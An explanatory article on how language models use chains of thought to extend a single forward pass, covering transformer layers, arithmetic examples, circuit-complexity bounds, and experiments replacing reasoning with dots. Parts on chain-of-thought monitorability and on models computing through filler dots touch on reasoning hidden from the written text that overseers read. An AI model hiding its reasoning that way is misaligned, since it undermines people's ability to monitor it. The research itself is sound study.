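# How language models extend their abilities by reading their own output

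## How a model reads its own output

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. It runs the same fixed series of calculations for every piece, whether that piece is the next word of a nursery rhyme or the answer to a hard sum. But whatever the model writes becomes part of the text it reads next. It can therefore write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue from there, which lets it work on a problem for much longer than one prediction allows.

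Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, credits this loop with most of the advances in AI reasoning over the past two years. The loop also produces text that developers read for signs that a model is misbehaving. These uses raise the questions of whether a limit on the calculation in each prediction also limits what the whole system can do, and how much of a model's reasoning appears in the text.

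### One token at a time

The small pieces are tokens, which are usually words or parts of words drawn from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a small public model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Nearly all current models share its basic design, the transformer. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) retrains GPT-2 from scratch and gives its dimensions, which are small enough to follow.

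The program first replaces each token of the input with a list of 768 numbers. The lists then go through 12 layers in order. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, mixes information from earlier positions in the text into the list at each position. The second, a feed-forward network, transforms each position's list separately. The numbers the program computes along the way are called activations, and people can't read them directly.

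At the top of the stack, the model turns the list at the last position, h, into a prediction of the next token. It multiplies h by a large table of learned numbers, W, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. In the notation of *RecycleGPT* (2023), these probabilities are softmax(Wh). The program either takes the most likely token or samples one, which means drawing it at random according to the probabilities. It then appends the token to the input and runs the procedure again.

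A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. A 500-token answer takes about 500 forward passes, each through the same 12 layers. A model's context window is the text it can read at once, and text outside it has no effect on the next token. GPT-2's window holds 1,024 tokens. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, could take up to a million, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026).

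### Which way information can flow

A layer working on one position can use what the layer below it produced at that position and at every earlier one. It can't use its own output from earlier positions or the output of any higher layer. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) stated this rule early, in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, and noted an odd consequence. By the time a model works on token 101, it has already finished all the layers for token 100, but the lower layers can't use what the higher layers produced.

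Suppose GPT-2 works something out in layer 9 while processing token 100. From then on, layers 10, 11 and 12 can use it at later positions. Layers 1 to 9 can't. If the next step of the reasoning builds on that result, its own result will appear in layer 10 at the earliest, the one after that in layer 11, and soon the stack runs out. (Models do store some numbers from earlier positions for reuse, the "keys and values" that Raschka describes in an explainer on transformer designs. This saves repeating work. It doesn't open a way down, because each layer reads only the stored numbers for its own height.)

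Information gets from a model's top layer back to its bottom layer through tokens. The top layer's output determines the next token, which enters at the bottom on the following pass. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough chain of serial reasoning must pass through the written text at some point. This holds for the standard design, but Hashim relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model passes activations through some of its layers more than once.

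Fan and colleagues tested how much the rule limits transformers. They trained small ones to follow made-up programs of 100 statements, such as "set x to 5" or "if x is 4, add 1 to y", in which each value can depend on the one before. With three variables to track, a four-layer transformer got 33.7% right. A modified version, in which every layer could read a blend of all the layers' results from earlier positions, got 99.1%. Doubling the ordinary transformer to eight layers raised its score only to 47.4%, and with five variables the extra layers lowered it, so a shortage of layers can't be the whole explanation. Not every chain of updates needs a layer per step, either. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) point out in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that some can be reduced to a single calculation. For example, a coin turned over forty times ends with the same side up as it started,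 because forty is even.

A system is recurrent if it computes each new state from its own previous states. A single pass through a transformer is not recurrent, but Zhang, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought ≃ Recurrent*, argue that writing out steps approximately restores recurrence. Their example is the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the two before it. Someone who writes down the numbers can keep extending the sequence with one addition at a time, but someone who writes down only whether each number exceeds 1,000 has to start over, because the next addition needs the numbers themselves.

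So the text works as recurrence to the extent that it holds the state of the calculation, but each token holds little. A token from a vocabulary of 50,257 carries at most about 15.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 50,257), while the activations behind it are 768 separate numbers. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) expected this limit to stop small errors from accumulating, since a slightly inexact 7 in the activations becomes an exact 7 once the model writes it.

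An example from Mozer and colleagues shows why a model needs written state and that having it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. They asked Google's Gemini 3, in its fast mode, to think of a number from 1 to 100 and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60 and later "higher" to 70, which no number satisfies. It had never written a number down, so later passes had none to read. The thinking version wrote down 42, but still answered "lower" when the user guessed 42.

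### One multiplication, at once and in steps

Take 983 × 43, which is 42,269, and suppose that each digit is a token of its own. A person working on paper starts from the right. For each column, as Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, set it out, one adds up the products of the digit pairs that belong there, plus the carry from the column before:

| Column | Digit products | Plus carry | Write | Carry |
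|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3×3 = 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Tens | 8×3 + 3×4 = 36 | 36 | 6 | 3 |
| Hundreds | 9×3 + 8×4 = 59 | 62 | 2 | 6 |
| Thousands | 9×4 = 36 | 42 | 42 | – |

A model that answers at once writes the leftmost digit first, so its first pass has to produce the 4 before any of these columns are written out. That is fairly easy, since 1,000 × 43 is a close enough estimate. The next digit is harder because it is a 2 only after a carry of 3 from the tens to the hundreds and a carry of 6 from the hundreds to the thousands. The second pass must compute all of this correctly in its activations, and the 4 already written is little help. The middle digits of a long product depend on the most digit pairs, and *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) found that small models get those digits wrong most often.

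Carries cause trouble in plain addition too. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked leading models of 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and to write just the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, except in a version of Gemini that could run code. Most of the mistakes of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were carries missed or invented where a column came to 10 or 9. (Some of the models were of the kind that reasons at length first, and an instruction about the answer doesn't necessarily stop hidden steps.)

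Some of these failures, though, come from the training rather than a lack of layers. Bai and colleagues trained a transformer with only two layers to multiply four-digit numbers with no written steps, and it reached 100% accuracy. They began training with the steps written out and removed a few more at each stage. The finished model uses the permitted route, in which the first layer computes digit products and leaves them at earlier positions, and the second layer collects the ones it needs. It also writes its answers units first, which avoids the problem of the leading digit. With ordinary training on questions and answers, the same network failed to learn a working method and stayed below 1%, as did a network with 12 layers.

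Now let the model write out the partial products and keep a running total:

| Partial product | Running total |
|---|---|
| 900 × 40 = 36,000 | 36,000 |
| 900 × 3 = 2,700 | 38,700 |
| 80 × 40 = 3,200 | 41,900 |
| 80 × 3 = 240 | 42,140 |
| 3 × 40 = 120 | 42,260 |
| 3 × 3 = 9 | 42,269 |

Each pass here only has to multiply two single digits, count zeros, work out one digit of a sum of two numbers, or copy. Once 38,700 is in the output, every later pass can use it from the first layer onward. The final answer is a copy of the last total.

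The running totals in the second column matter. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes very small models that wrote out partial products for this same problem without running totals. They got the digit products and the zeros right, but then had to add as many as nine numbers in one step. They gave the wrong answer, 43,992, and scored 0.0% on multi-digit multiplication overall. Writing steps down helps only if each remaining step is small enough for the model to do.

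These steps are easy for large current models. *LLM Mental Math*, by the GitHub user sanand0 (2025), is an informal test in which models may show their working. In its June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 multiplications right, including nine-digit numbers multiplied together.

### Three loops

The lines in that last table are a chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes and reads back before it answers. This text sits in the context window next to the question, and nobody judges it separately. The model may write "wait" and redo a line, but the mistake and the correction are both part of the same continuous text. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly describes scratchpads as preserving earlier results for later steps without checking the move from one step to the next.

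In a self-critique loop, the model judges its answer in a separate step. It drafts an answer, then responds to one prompt to find faults in the draft and another to revise it. If the draft gives 43,992 as the product of two numbers ending in 3, a decent critique would point out that the last digit should be 9. The draft and critique usually share a context window, though the surrounding program can instead put only the draft in a fresh window for the critique. The critic is still a model, often the same one, and may well have the blind spots that produced the error. If a calculator or a test suite checks the draft instead, the result adds information from outside the model.

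A memory file is stored on disk, outside the context window. The model writes a command to save some text, the surrounding program carries it out, and a later run with an empty window loads the text, perhaps days later. Unless someone builds in a check, nothing verifies the saved text. If a run on Monday saves the wrong product of two numbers, Tuesday's run receives it as one more line of input, without the working that might have revealed the error.

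In practice, these loops are nested. A model on a long programming job may reason through each change, criticise the result and save notes for its next session. It has to read those notes, like the rest of its output, as tokens that enter at its first layer.

### From scratchpads to reasoning models

People had trained models to write out their reasoning since at least 2017, but Nye and colleagues gave the clearest account of it as a way around the single pass. They reasoned that a model with a fixed number of layers can't spend more computation on a harder problem before it answers, so it should write first. They trained models to put their working into a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6, carry 1, and then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8. With a scratchpad, models above a certain size learned to add numbers of up to eight digits, and had some success with nine and ten.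 Without one, models failed at every size tested, up to a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Writing line-by-line traces also raised a larger model's accuracy at predicting the output of simple Python programs from 20% to 41.5%. But models have to learn the format, and on programs written by people, with only 374 training tasks, the scratchpad did worse than answering directly, 5% against 10%.

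Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got the effect with no extra training. They put eight worked examples in the prompt, and the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled their scores on a set of school word problems. The method worked only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and scored lower than they had without it. When the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, it did about as well as with no reasoning, so extra tokens alone didn't cause the gain. The same happened when it wrote the reasoning after the answer, which suggests that the text had to be meaningful and come before the answer to help.

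The next step was to train models to use such text well. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), dates the company's first convincing results to a mid-2023 project called RLSlow. OpenAI presented the first product, o1, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024). It trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to good ones. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 averaged 74%, against 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. Its accuracy kept rising as it spent more time on the chain of thought.

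OpenAI published few details of the method. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave many more a few months later, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To train an experimental model, R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts at each question and rewarded them for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning between the right markers. The reward did not depend on what the reasoning contained. During training, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches. Its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. The chains were also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced accuracy.

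## How much computation written steps add in theory

Writing down running totals turned 983 × 43 into a series of small calculations. Theorists have asked more generally which problems a transformer can't solve in a single forward pass, and how many written steps it needs to solve them. They study these questions by comparing transformers with simpler models of computation that they have studied for decades.

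### Circuits and complexity classes

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that each take in 0s and 1s and output a 0 or a 1. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate flips its input. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the largest number of gates that any signal passes through on its way to the output, which is how many operations must happen one after another. Each circuit handles inputs of one length, n, and theorists study how size and depth must grow with n.

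A complexity class is a set of problems that some limited kind of machine can solve. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) uses several of the classes below to describe which problems transformers can solve. The circuits in the table may have any number of gates that is polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³.

| Class | What it allows | Example problem |
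|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth, whose AND and OR gates take any number of inputs | Adding two n-digit numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 if more than half their inputs are 1 | Multiplying two n-digit numbers |
| NC1 | Circuits whose depth grows like log n, with at most two inputs per gate | Composing n permutations of five objects |
| L | A computer with about log n bits of working memory | Following arrows from A to see if they lead to B, when each place has one exit |
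| P | A computer that runs for a polynomial number of steps | Working out the output of a given circuit |
| P/poly | Circuits of any depth, with an unrelated design for each n if need be | Everything in P, and some problems that no single program solves |

Each class contains the ones above it. Addition is in AC0 even though it involves carries, because a few levels of wide gates can check every possible carry at once. A carry reaches a column exactly when some column to the right produces one and every column between passes it on. Multiplication is not in AC0 because it involves adding many numbers, which requires counting, and AC0 circuits can't count. The odd last example is possible because a circuit family can have an answer built in for each input length, even where no program could compute those answers.

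### Why a single pass falls inside TC0

A longer input makes a transformer's computation wider but no deeper. GPT-2 runs 12 layers whether the input has ten tokens or a thousand. Within a layer, each position multiplies and compares small numbers, which small circuits can do in parallel. Attention also averages values from up to n positions in an n-token input. This requires counting, which circuits of majority gates can do in constant depth. The feed-forward network then does the same fixed calculation at every position. A constant number of levels of gates can therefore simulate each layer, and stacking these circuits gives one whose depth depends on the model and not on the length of the input.

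Kolaitis and Sengupta give this as the basic argument behind the results that put single-pass transformers inside TC0. The argument assumes that the number of layers stays fixed as n grows, and that the model stores each number with about log n bits, enough to tell n positions apart. If the number of bits also stays fixed, the model can no longer count over long inputs and is limited to AC0, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*.

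TC0 includes multiplication, division and finding a median, so a two-layer transformer that multiplies without writing anything down is consistent with the theory. But if some widely held conjectures are right, TC0 excludes following a machine through a long series of states, finding a route through one-way streets, and solving systems of linear equations.

### Logarithmic, linear and polynomial chains

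How much a chain of thought adds depends on how its length grows with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write CoT(t(n)) for the set of problems that some transformer can solve after writing t(n) tokens in response to n. They compare it with what a Turing machine can do. This is an idealised computer whose control unit moves along a tape one cell at a time, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table of rules. TIME and SPACE stand for the problems it can solve within a given number of steps or tape cells. With ⊆ for "is contained in", the results are:

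TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²), ignoring logarithmic factors

The first part means that t written tokens are enough to carry out t steps of a Turing machine. The other parts are upper limits, which hold because a Turing machine can also simulate a transformer. The machine has to run n + t(n) passes, each looking back over at most n + t(n) positions, which is where the squares come from. It can save memory by keeping only the tokens and recomputing the activations when it needs them.

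| Steps written | For n = 1,000 | Within reach | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Multiplication, median | TC0 |
| About log n | 10 | No clear gain | L, later lowered to TC0 |
| About n | 1,000 | Any machine with a fixed number of states | About n² time and n memory |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | Routes through one-way streets | About n⁴ time and n² memory |
| Any polynomial | – | All of P | P |

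Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that a logarithmic chain helps with, and an argument from Li and colleagues explains why. If the model writes ten tokens, each a 0 or a 1, there are only 1,024 possible texts. A circuit can check them all in parallel and pick the one in which every token is what the model would have written at that point. This makes the circuit larger but hardly any deeper. A thousand tokens would need 2^1000 parallel checks, so this method fails once the chain grows in proportion to the input.

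With a linear chain, a transformer can simulate any machine that has a fixed number of internal states, such as a combination lock, by writing down the state after each input. With polynomial chains, it can solve exactly the problems in P. However, Merrill and Sabharwal expect polynomial chains to be impractical for large models. A quadratic chain for a 1,000-token question would fill the million-token window of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

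### How tokens hold the state of a machine

A proof by construction shows that a model can carry out t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. Each token records, for one step, the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The text never shows the whole tape, so the model has to reconstruct the part it needs on each pass.

The model first works out the machine's position, using attention to average the moves in the earlier tokens. If the moves so far were right, right, left and right, the average is 2/4, and the machine is two cells to the right of its start. The model then finds the most recent step at which the machine was in the same cell and reads the symbol the machine wrote there. The feed-forward network looks up the rule for this state and symbol, and the model writes the result as the next token.

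The average for cell 2 is 2/4 after four moves but 2/10 after ten, so the two don't match. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, an operation in every transformer that rescales a list of numbers to a standard size. They apply it to the list (x, y, −x, −y), where x is the average and y is 1 divided by the number of moves. The lists for (2/4, 1/4) and (2/10, 1/10) differ only in scale, so normalisation makes them identical. Attention compares lists by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. For these normalised lists, the total is 1 exactly when the cells are the same.

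Li and colleagues prove that a transformer can imitate any circuit with T gates by writing T steps. For example, a circuit that computes "b and not a" has two gates. The first computes NOT a, and the second computes the AND of b and the first gate's output. If a = 0 and b = 1, the model writes 1 for the first gate, then reads that value together with b and writes 1 for the second. The model's code for each position specifies which gate comes next and where its inputs are. Attention fetches the inputs, and the feed-forward network computes the gate. Each written value re-enters the transformer at the first layer, so every gate needs the same number of layers, however deep the circuit is.

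With polynomially many steps, this covers all of P/poly, which is larger than P. The extra power comes from using a different transformer for each input length, with position codes that store the circuit for that length. Merrill and Sabharwal use one transformer for all lengths, which is closer to what people usually mean by a "program".

If the chain has no length limit, a transformer can imitate any Turing machine for as long as the machine runs. This makes it Turing-complete, meaning it can compute anything that any computer can. Early proofs needed numbers of unlimited precision or idealised attention, but a 2026 result that Kolaitis and Sengupta cite needs only ordinary softmax attention and logarithmic precision. All of these proofs depend on the model being able to look back over the whole chain, but a real context window is finite. What a model can do with limited working space is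 a separate question, which comes up with memory files.

### Rearranging five objects

The standard example of a problem that needs written steps is to apply a long list of rearrangements to five objects. Start with A B C D E:

| Instruction | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Swap the first two | B A C D E |
| Move the last to the front | E B A C D |
| Reverse the first three | A B E C D |
| Swap the second and fifth | A D E C B |

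With the current arrangement written down, each step is a lookup, and a thousand instructions take a thousand easy steps.

Without written steps, the model needs a shortcut that fits in a single pass. It can count coin flips because their order doesn't matter, but the order of these instructions does. If the first two instructions change places, the second arrangement is A E B C D. The model could combine neighbouring instructions into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on. That takes about log n rounds for n instructions, or ten for a thousand, so a long enough list needs more rounds than a model with a fixed number of layers can perform.

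Five is the smallest number of objects whose rearrangements nobody knows how to track with a constant-depth circuit. If x and y are rearrangements, the sequence "do x, do y, undo x, undo y" cancels completely when either is missing but can leave a rearrangement behind when both are present, so it works like an AND gate. With five objects, the remaining rearrangement can be of the same kind as x and y, so these gates can be nested to any depth, whereas with four or fewer, repeated nesting eventually leaves nothing. David Barrington proved in 1986 that sequences of this kind can express every problem in NC1. A constant-depth circuit for the five-object problem would therefore yield one for every problem in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

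Li and colleagues tested the theory by training transformers of different depths on four problems for up to a million steps, with a fresh batch of examples at each step. In one setting, the model wrote out the intermediate results before answering. In another, which they call "hint", the model was trained to predict the same intermediate results at earlier positions but couldn't read them back. The hint setting is a useful control because worked steps also give a model more to learn from, whether or not it can read them back.

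Shallow models with hints could add numbers modulo 7, a problem in TC0, at moderate lengths, and written steps helped mainly with longer inputs. On the five-object problem, models without written steps mostly stayed near 20%, the score from guessing which of the five objects goes in a position, while models with written steps solved it. Written steps also made a large difference in working out the output of a random circuit and in iterated squaring, which means repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after dividing by a prime. Cryptographers have built "time-lock puzzles" on squaring because they know no way to speed it up by working in parallel, although the small primes in this experiment don't meet their exact conditions. With written steps, a single layer was enough for iterated squaring.

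More recently, *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how many instructions a model can follow in a single pass. The instructions were drawn from the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Models that wrote no steps, but were trained with the correct running arrangement as a target at every position, kept track of about the first 8 instructions with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. A layer can therefore handle far more than one instruction, and a deep model could get through quite a long list before the theoretical limit showed. Models that wrote steps were right every time, even on the longest lists tested, which had 128 instructions.

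### How many steps a problem needs

These constructions show that a certain number of steps is enough. Proving that a shorter chain isn't enough is harder, because the proof has to rule out every possible way of reasoning. For proofs of this kind, Kolaitis and Sengupta point to *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which simplifies attention so that each attention unit reads only the position with the highest score.

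The argument is easiest to follow for parity, the question of whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s. The proof fixes part of the input so that every attention unit attends to the fixed part. Each activation then depends on only a few of the remaining bits. If the chain of written tokens is much shorter than the input, fixing a few more bits for each token determines the whole chain, including the answer, while some bits are still free. But flipping any free bit changes the parity, so the answer can't already be determined. The chain must therefore grow at least in proportion to the length of the input.

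In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) simplify transformers in another way. They split the text at an arbitrary point and let only a fixed number of summary bits and a fixed number of individual tokens pass from the earlier part to the later part. In their proofs, they find two inputs that have different answers but that the model cannot distinguish at any step.

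| Problem | Fewest steps, up to a constant factor | Best known chain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | n | n | Amiri and colleagues |
| Product of two n-bit numbers | n | n log n | Amiri and colleagues |
| Median of n numbers | n | n | Amiri and colleagues |
| Majority of n bits | n | n log n | Tomlinson and colleagues |
| Three numbers, one of them given, that sum to zero (modulo m) | n | n | Tomlinson and colleagues |
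| A route in a network with n places and m links | m | n² | Tomlinson and colleagues |

Some hard problems can be solved with a chain of steps shorter than the input. Tomlinson and colleagues show that to follow a trail of pointers through a list, a model needs a number of steps proportional to the length of the trail, however long the list is.

The two simplified models disagree with each other and with the circuit results. Majority takes a single gate in TC0 but a chain that grows linearly with the input in the second model. Parity needs a linear chain in the first model and none in the second, where a one-bit summary can carry the parity so far. Which bound applies to a real transformer depends on which bottleneck it has, and the proofs can't show that. Tomlinson and colleagues offer some evidence from experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose reasoning grew roughly in proportion to input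 length on the three problems they analysed. A model may write more than it needs to, but GPT-5.2's performance also fell substantially when they tightly limited its reasoning tokens.

A cruder method covers many more problems. One pass over n tokens takes about n² operations, so if every algorithm for a problem takes at least t(n) operations, a chain that solves it needs at least about t(n)/n² tokens. So no chain of polynomial length can solve every case of an NP-hard problem, such as finding the best timetable for a school, unless P = NP. In practice the method is of limited use, because researchers have proved very few good lower bounds on running time for specific problems.

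### Conjectures, precision and idealised parts

A single pass has been proved to stay inside TC0. The claim that rearranging five objects lies outside TC0 is still a conjecture, because nobody is known to have proved that TC0 and NC1 differ. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed as open the question of whether TC0 equals P, a much larger class. According to He and colleagues, no single pass can beat guessing on their version of the five-object problem once the input is long enough. Their result must assume that TC0 and NC1 differ, since a proof without that assumption would itself show that they do.

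Most specialists believe the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1, but recent results have refuted one common belief in complexity theory and confirmed another. In October 2026, OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. Many researchers had assumed this hypothesis, which holds that a basic logic puzzle takes exponential time. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that most experts expected to be true. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, now thinks a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. If TC0 and NC1 turned out to be equal, a constant-depth circuit for the five-object problem would exist, but it might be enormous, and its existence would not change the failures already observed in trained models.

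Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved in 2024, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that an ordinary transformer with L layers can't compose a certain sequence of functions in one pass if it is too narrow for its input. According to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), this holds when the number of attention heads, times the size of each, times the bits of precision, is at most n to the power 2^(−4L), where n is the input length in tokens. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so a two-layer model as wide as GPT-2, with 16-bit numbers, would meet the condition only for inputs of at least about 10^1047 tokens. The theorem therefore shows that depth matters in principle, but it doesn't apply to prompts of any practical length.

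Precision is another weak point, because real models use a fixed number format, often 16 bits, whatever the length of the input. Li and colleagues note that the format of Meta's Llama 2 has no number between 256 and 258, so that model can't represent an equal average over 257 tokens exactly. Taken literally, a fixed format puts real models in AC0, so they couldn't compute something as simple as parity on long inputs. But today's prompts may not be long enough for this limit to matter, since 16 bits are close to log n for all of them. Li and colleagues give this as the reason their own 16-bit models could add modulo 7.

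The constructions also use parts that ordinary transformers lack. To imitate a Turing machine, Merrill and Sabharwal need attention that spreads its weight exactly evenly over the positions it selects, positions that can't attend to themselves, and a slightly more general form of layer normalisation. Their upper limits on what transformers can compute hold with or without these changes.

### What training finds

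The largest gap in the theory is between what a transformer can compute with some setting of its weights and what it learns to compute in training. A proof that no setting can solve a problem holds however the model is trained, but a proof that some setting can solve it doesn't show that training will find that setting. Merrill and Sabharwal state that their constructions don't imply that transformers can learn to use written steps well.

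A chain of thought can be necessary in practice even for problems that a transformer could in theory solve without one. Parity is the clearest case. It lies in TC0, and researchers have built transformers by hand that solve it in one pass, but trained transformers fail on long strings unless they write out the running parity. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin explain this failure through sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped, and Amiri and colleagues build on their explanation. Flipping any bit changes the parity, and a transformer can represent such a sensitive function only with very finely tuned weights, which training rarely reaches or keeps. The middle digits of a product are also highly sensitive, which helps explain why small models struggle with them. Written steps help because each new token then depends on only a few others.

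He and colleagues found a similar gap with a different set of 60 elements. The order in which these elements are composed also matters, but a constant-depth circuit can compose them. Models without written steps got only a quarter of the answers right on lists of 128 elements. A model would get that score by working out the part of the answer that doesn't depend on order and guessing the rest, so the models had not learned the circuit.

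It can also miss ways of writing intermediate results that would work. In the same experiments, models that wrote every running result solved the five-object problem, but models that wrote only every second one, or fewer, stayed at chance. A shortage of layers is very unlikely to be the reason, because four layers could track about 30 instructions without any writing. For parity, however, Amiri and colleagues could leave out up to two of every three intermediate results before accuracy fell.

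Large general-purpose models don't automatically do what the theory allows either. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the five-object problem, phrased as rotating an object. The prompt listed the result of each rotation from every starting orientation, so the task needed only one lookup per rotation. With its full chain of thought, the model was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. With more than eight, it was never right more than 7.5% of the time. The tiny transformers trained only on this problem handled 128 steps without a mistake, which suggests that Qwen3 had the capacity for the task but no reliable method for it.

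## Whether the written text carries the reasoning

The proofs about written steps assume that each token holds a result that later passes need. Trained models may not use their text that way. A model could reach its answer through calculations that don't appear in the text, or compute the answer first and write the reasons afterwards. Researchers have tested these possibilities by replacing the text with dots, cutting it short, inserting mistakes in it and reading the model's activations while it writes.

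### Seventeen bits per token

In a model with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each written token carries at most 17 bits, because 131,072 is 2^17 and choosing one token settles 17 yes-or-no questions. If the model uses a vector of 8,192 16-bit numbers to choose each token, that vector holds 131,072 bits (the match with the vocabulary size is a coincidence). The model would need about 7,700 tokens to write all of it down. These sizes are similar to those of DeepSeek V3, a large open model with a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens and vectors of about 7,000 numbers, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026).

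Both figures are upper limits. A token that the model had a 90% chance of writing carries only about 0.15 bits, and much of a chain of thought is nearly that predictable. The vector probably also carries far less than its limit.

The 17-bit limit also applies only to the route from the top layer back to the first. Each layer can read the numbers that the same layer stored at earlier positions, and these hold far more information than a token does. A model that writes only a row of dots can still use this second route, but the dots carry no results back to the first layer. Much of the evidence below depends on the difference between the two routes.

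Some information is lost when the model writes. If the top layer gives 6 a probability of 55% and 7 a probability of 40%, and the model writes 6, the first layer of the next pass receives the same input as if 6 had been certain.

An intermediate result may be more stable in written text than in the activations. If each of ten steps adds an error of 0.1 to a number in the activations, the result can end up off by a whole unit. Nye and colleagues expected that writing the number down after each step would round the error away. But if the model rounds the wrong way, it writes a wrong digit that looks no different from a correct one. The case for stability is still more an argument than a measurement. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers damage the text and see whether the model recovers.

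### Three explanations for the gains

On the working-memory account, the words hold intermediate results, as the running totals did for 983 × 43. On the extra-computation account, the words hardly matter. Each added token gives the model one more position at which to calculate in parallel, and any token would do. On the afterthought account, the model has settled on its answer in its activations before it writes, and the text only follows along. The three accounts predict different things:

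| Test | Working memory | Extra computation | Afterthought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the text with dots | The gain disappears | The gain remains | There was no gain to lose |
| Cut the text short | The answer often changes | Accuracy falls as tokens disappear | The answer stays the same |
| Plant a mistake | The answer changes, unless the model notices | The answer stays the same | The answer stays the same |
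| Train on irrelevant steps | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds up | Accuracy holds up |
| Look for the answer in the activations | It appears near the end | It appears once there are enough tokens | It is there from the start |

More than one account can be true of the same model, even within a single answer.

### Dots in place of words

Early experiments found no benefit from extra computation alone. Wei and colleagues' row of dots didn't help the models of 2022, and Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic got the same result in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and replaced its reasoning with dots, up to the length of its longest chain of thought. Accuracy didn't rise on any set and dipped slightly on some.

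Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can nevertheless learn to use dots. The task was to decide whether a list contains three items whose digits add up to a multiple of ten in every position. The list 01, 10, 73, 27 does, because the last three items have first digits 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and second digits 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. On lists of 12 three-digit items, a four-layer model scored 66% when it answered immediately, which is close to guessing, and 100% with a row of dots before the answer.

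One way to do this is to add up a different pair of items at each dot's position in one layer, then look in the next layer for a third item that completes the sum. At the answer position, the model then checks whether there was a match at any of the dots. The model can process all the dots in parallel, so a few layers are enough however many pairs there are.

Teaching models to use the dots was hard. The models that succeeded had trained on a mixture of dots and written-out sums of pairs. Models that trained on dots alone did no better than models that answered immediately. When the written examples contained steps that depended on earlier steps, the models failed to use the dots in eight of nine runs.

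Dots also can't replace steps that must happen in order. They are the same for every problem, so adding them only lengthens the input and doesn't make the computation deeper. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with any polynomial number of dots is still limited to TC0.

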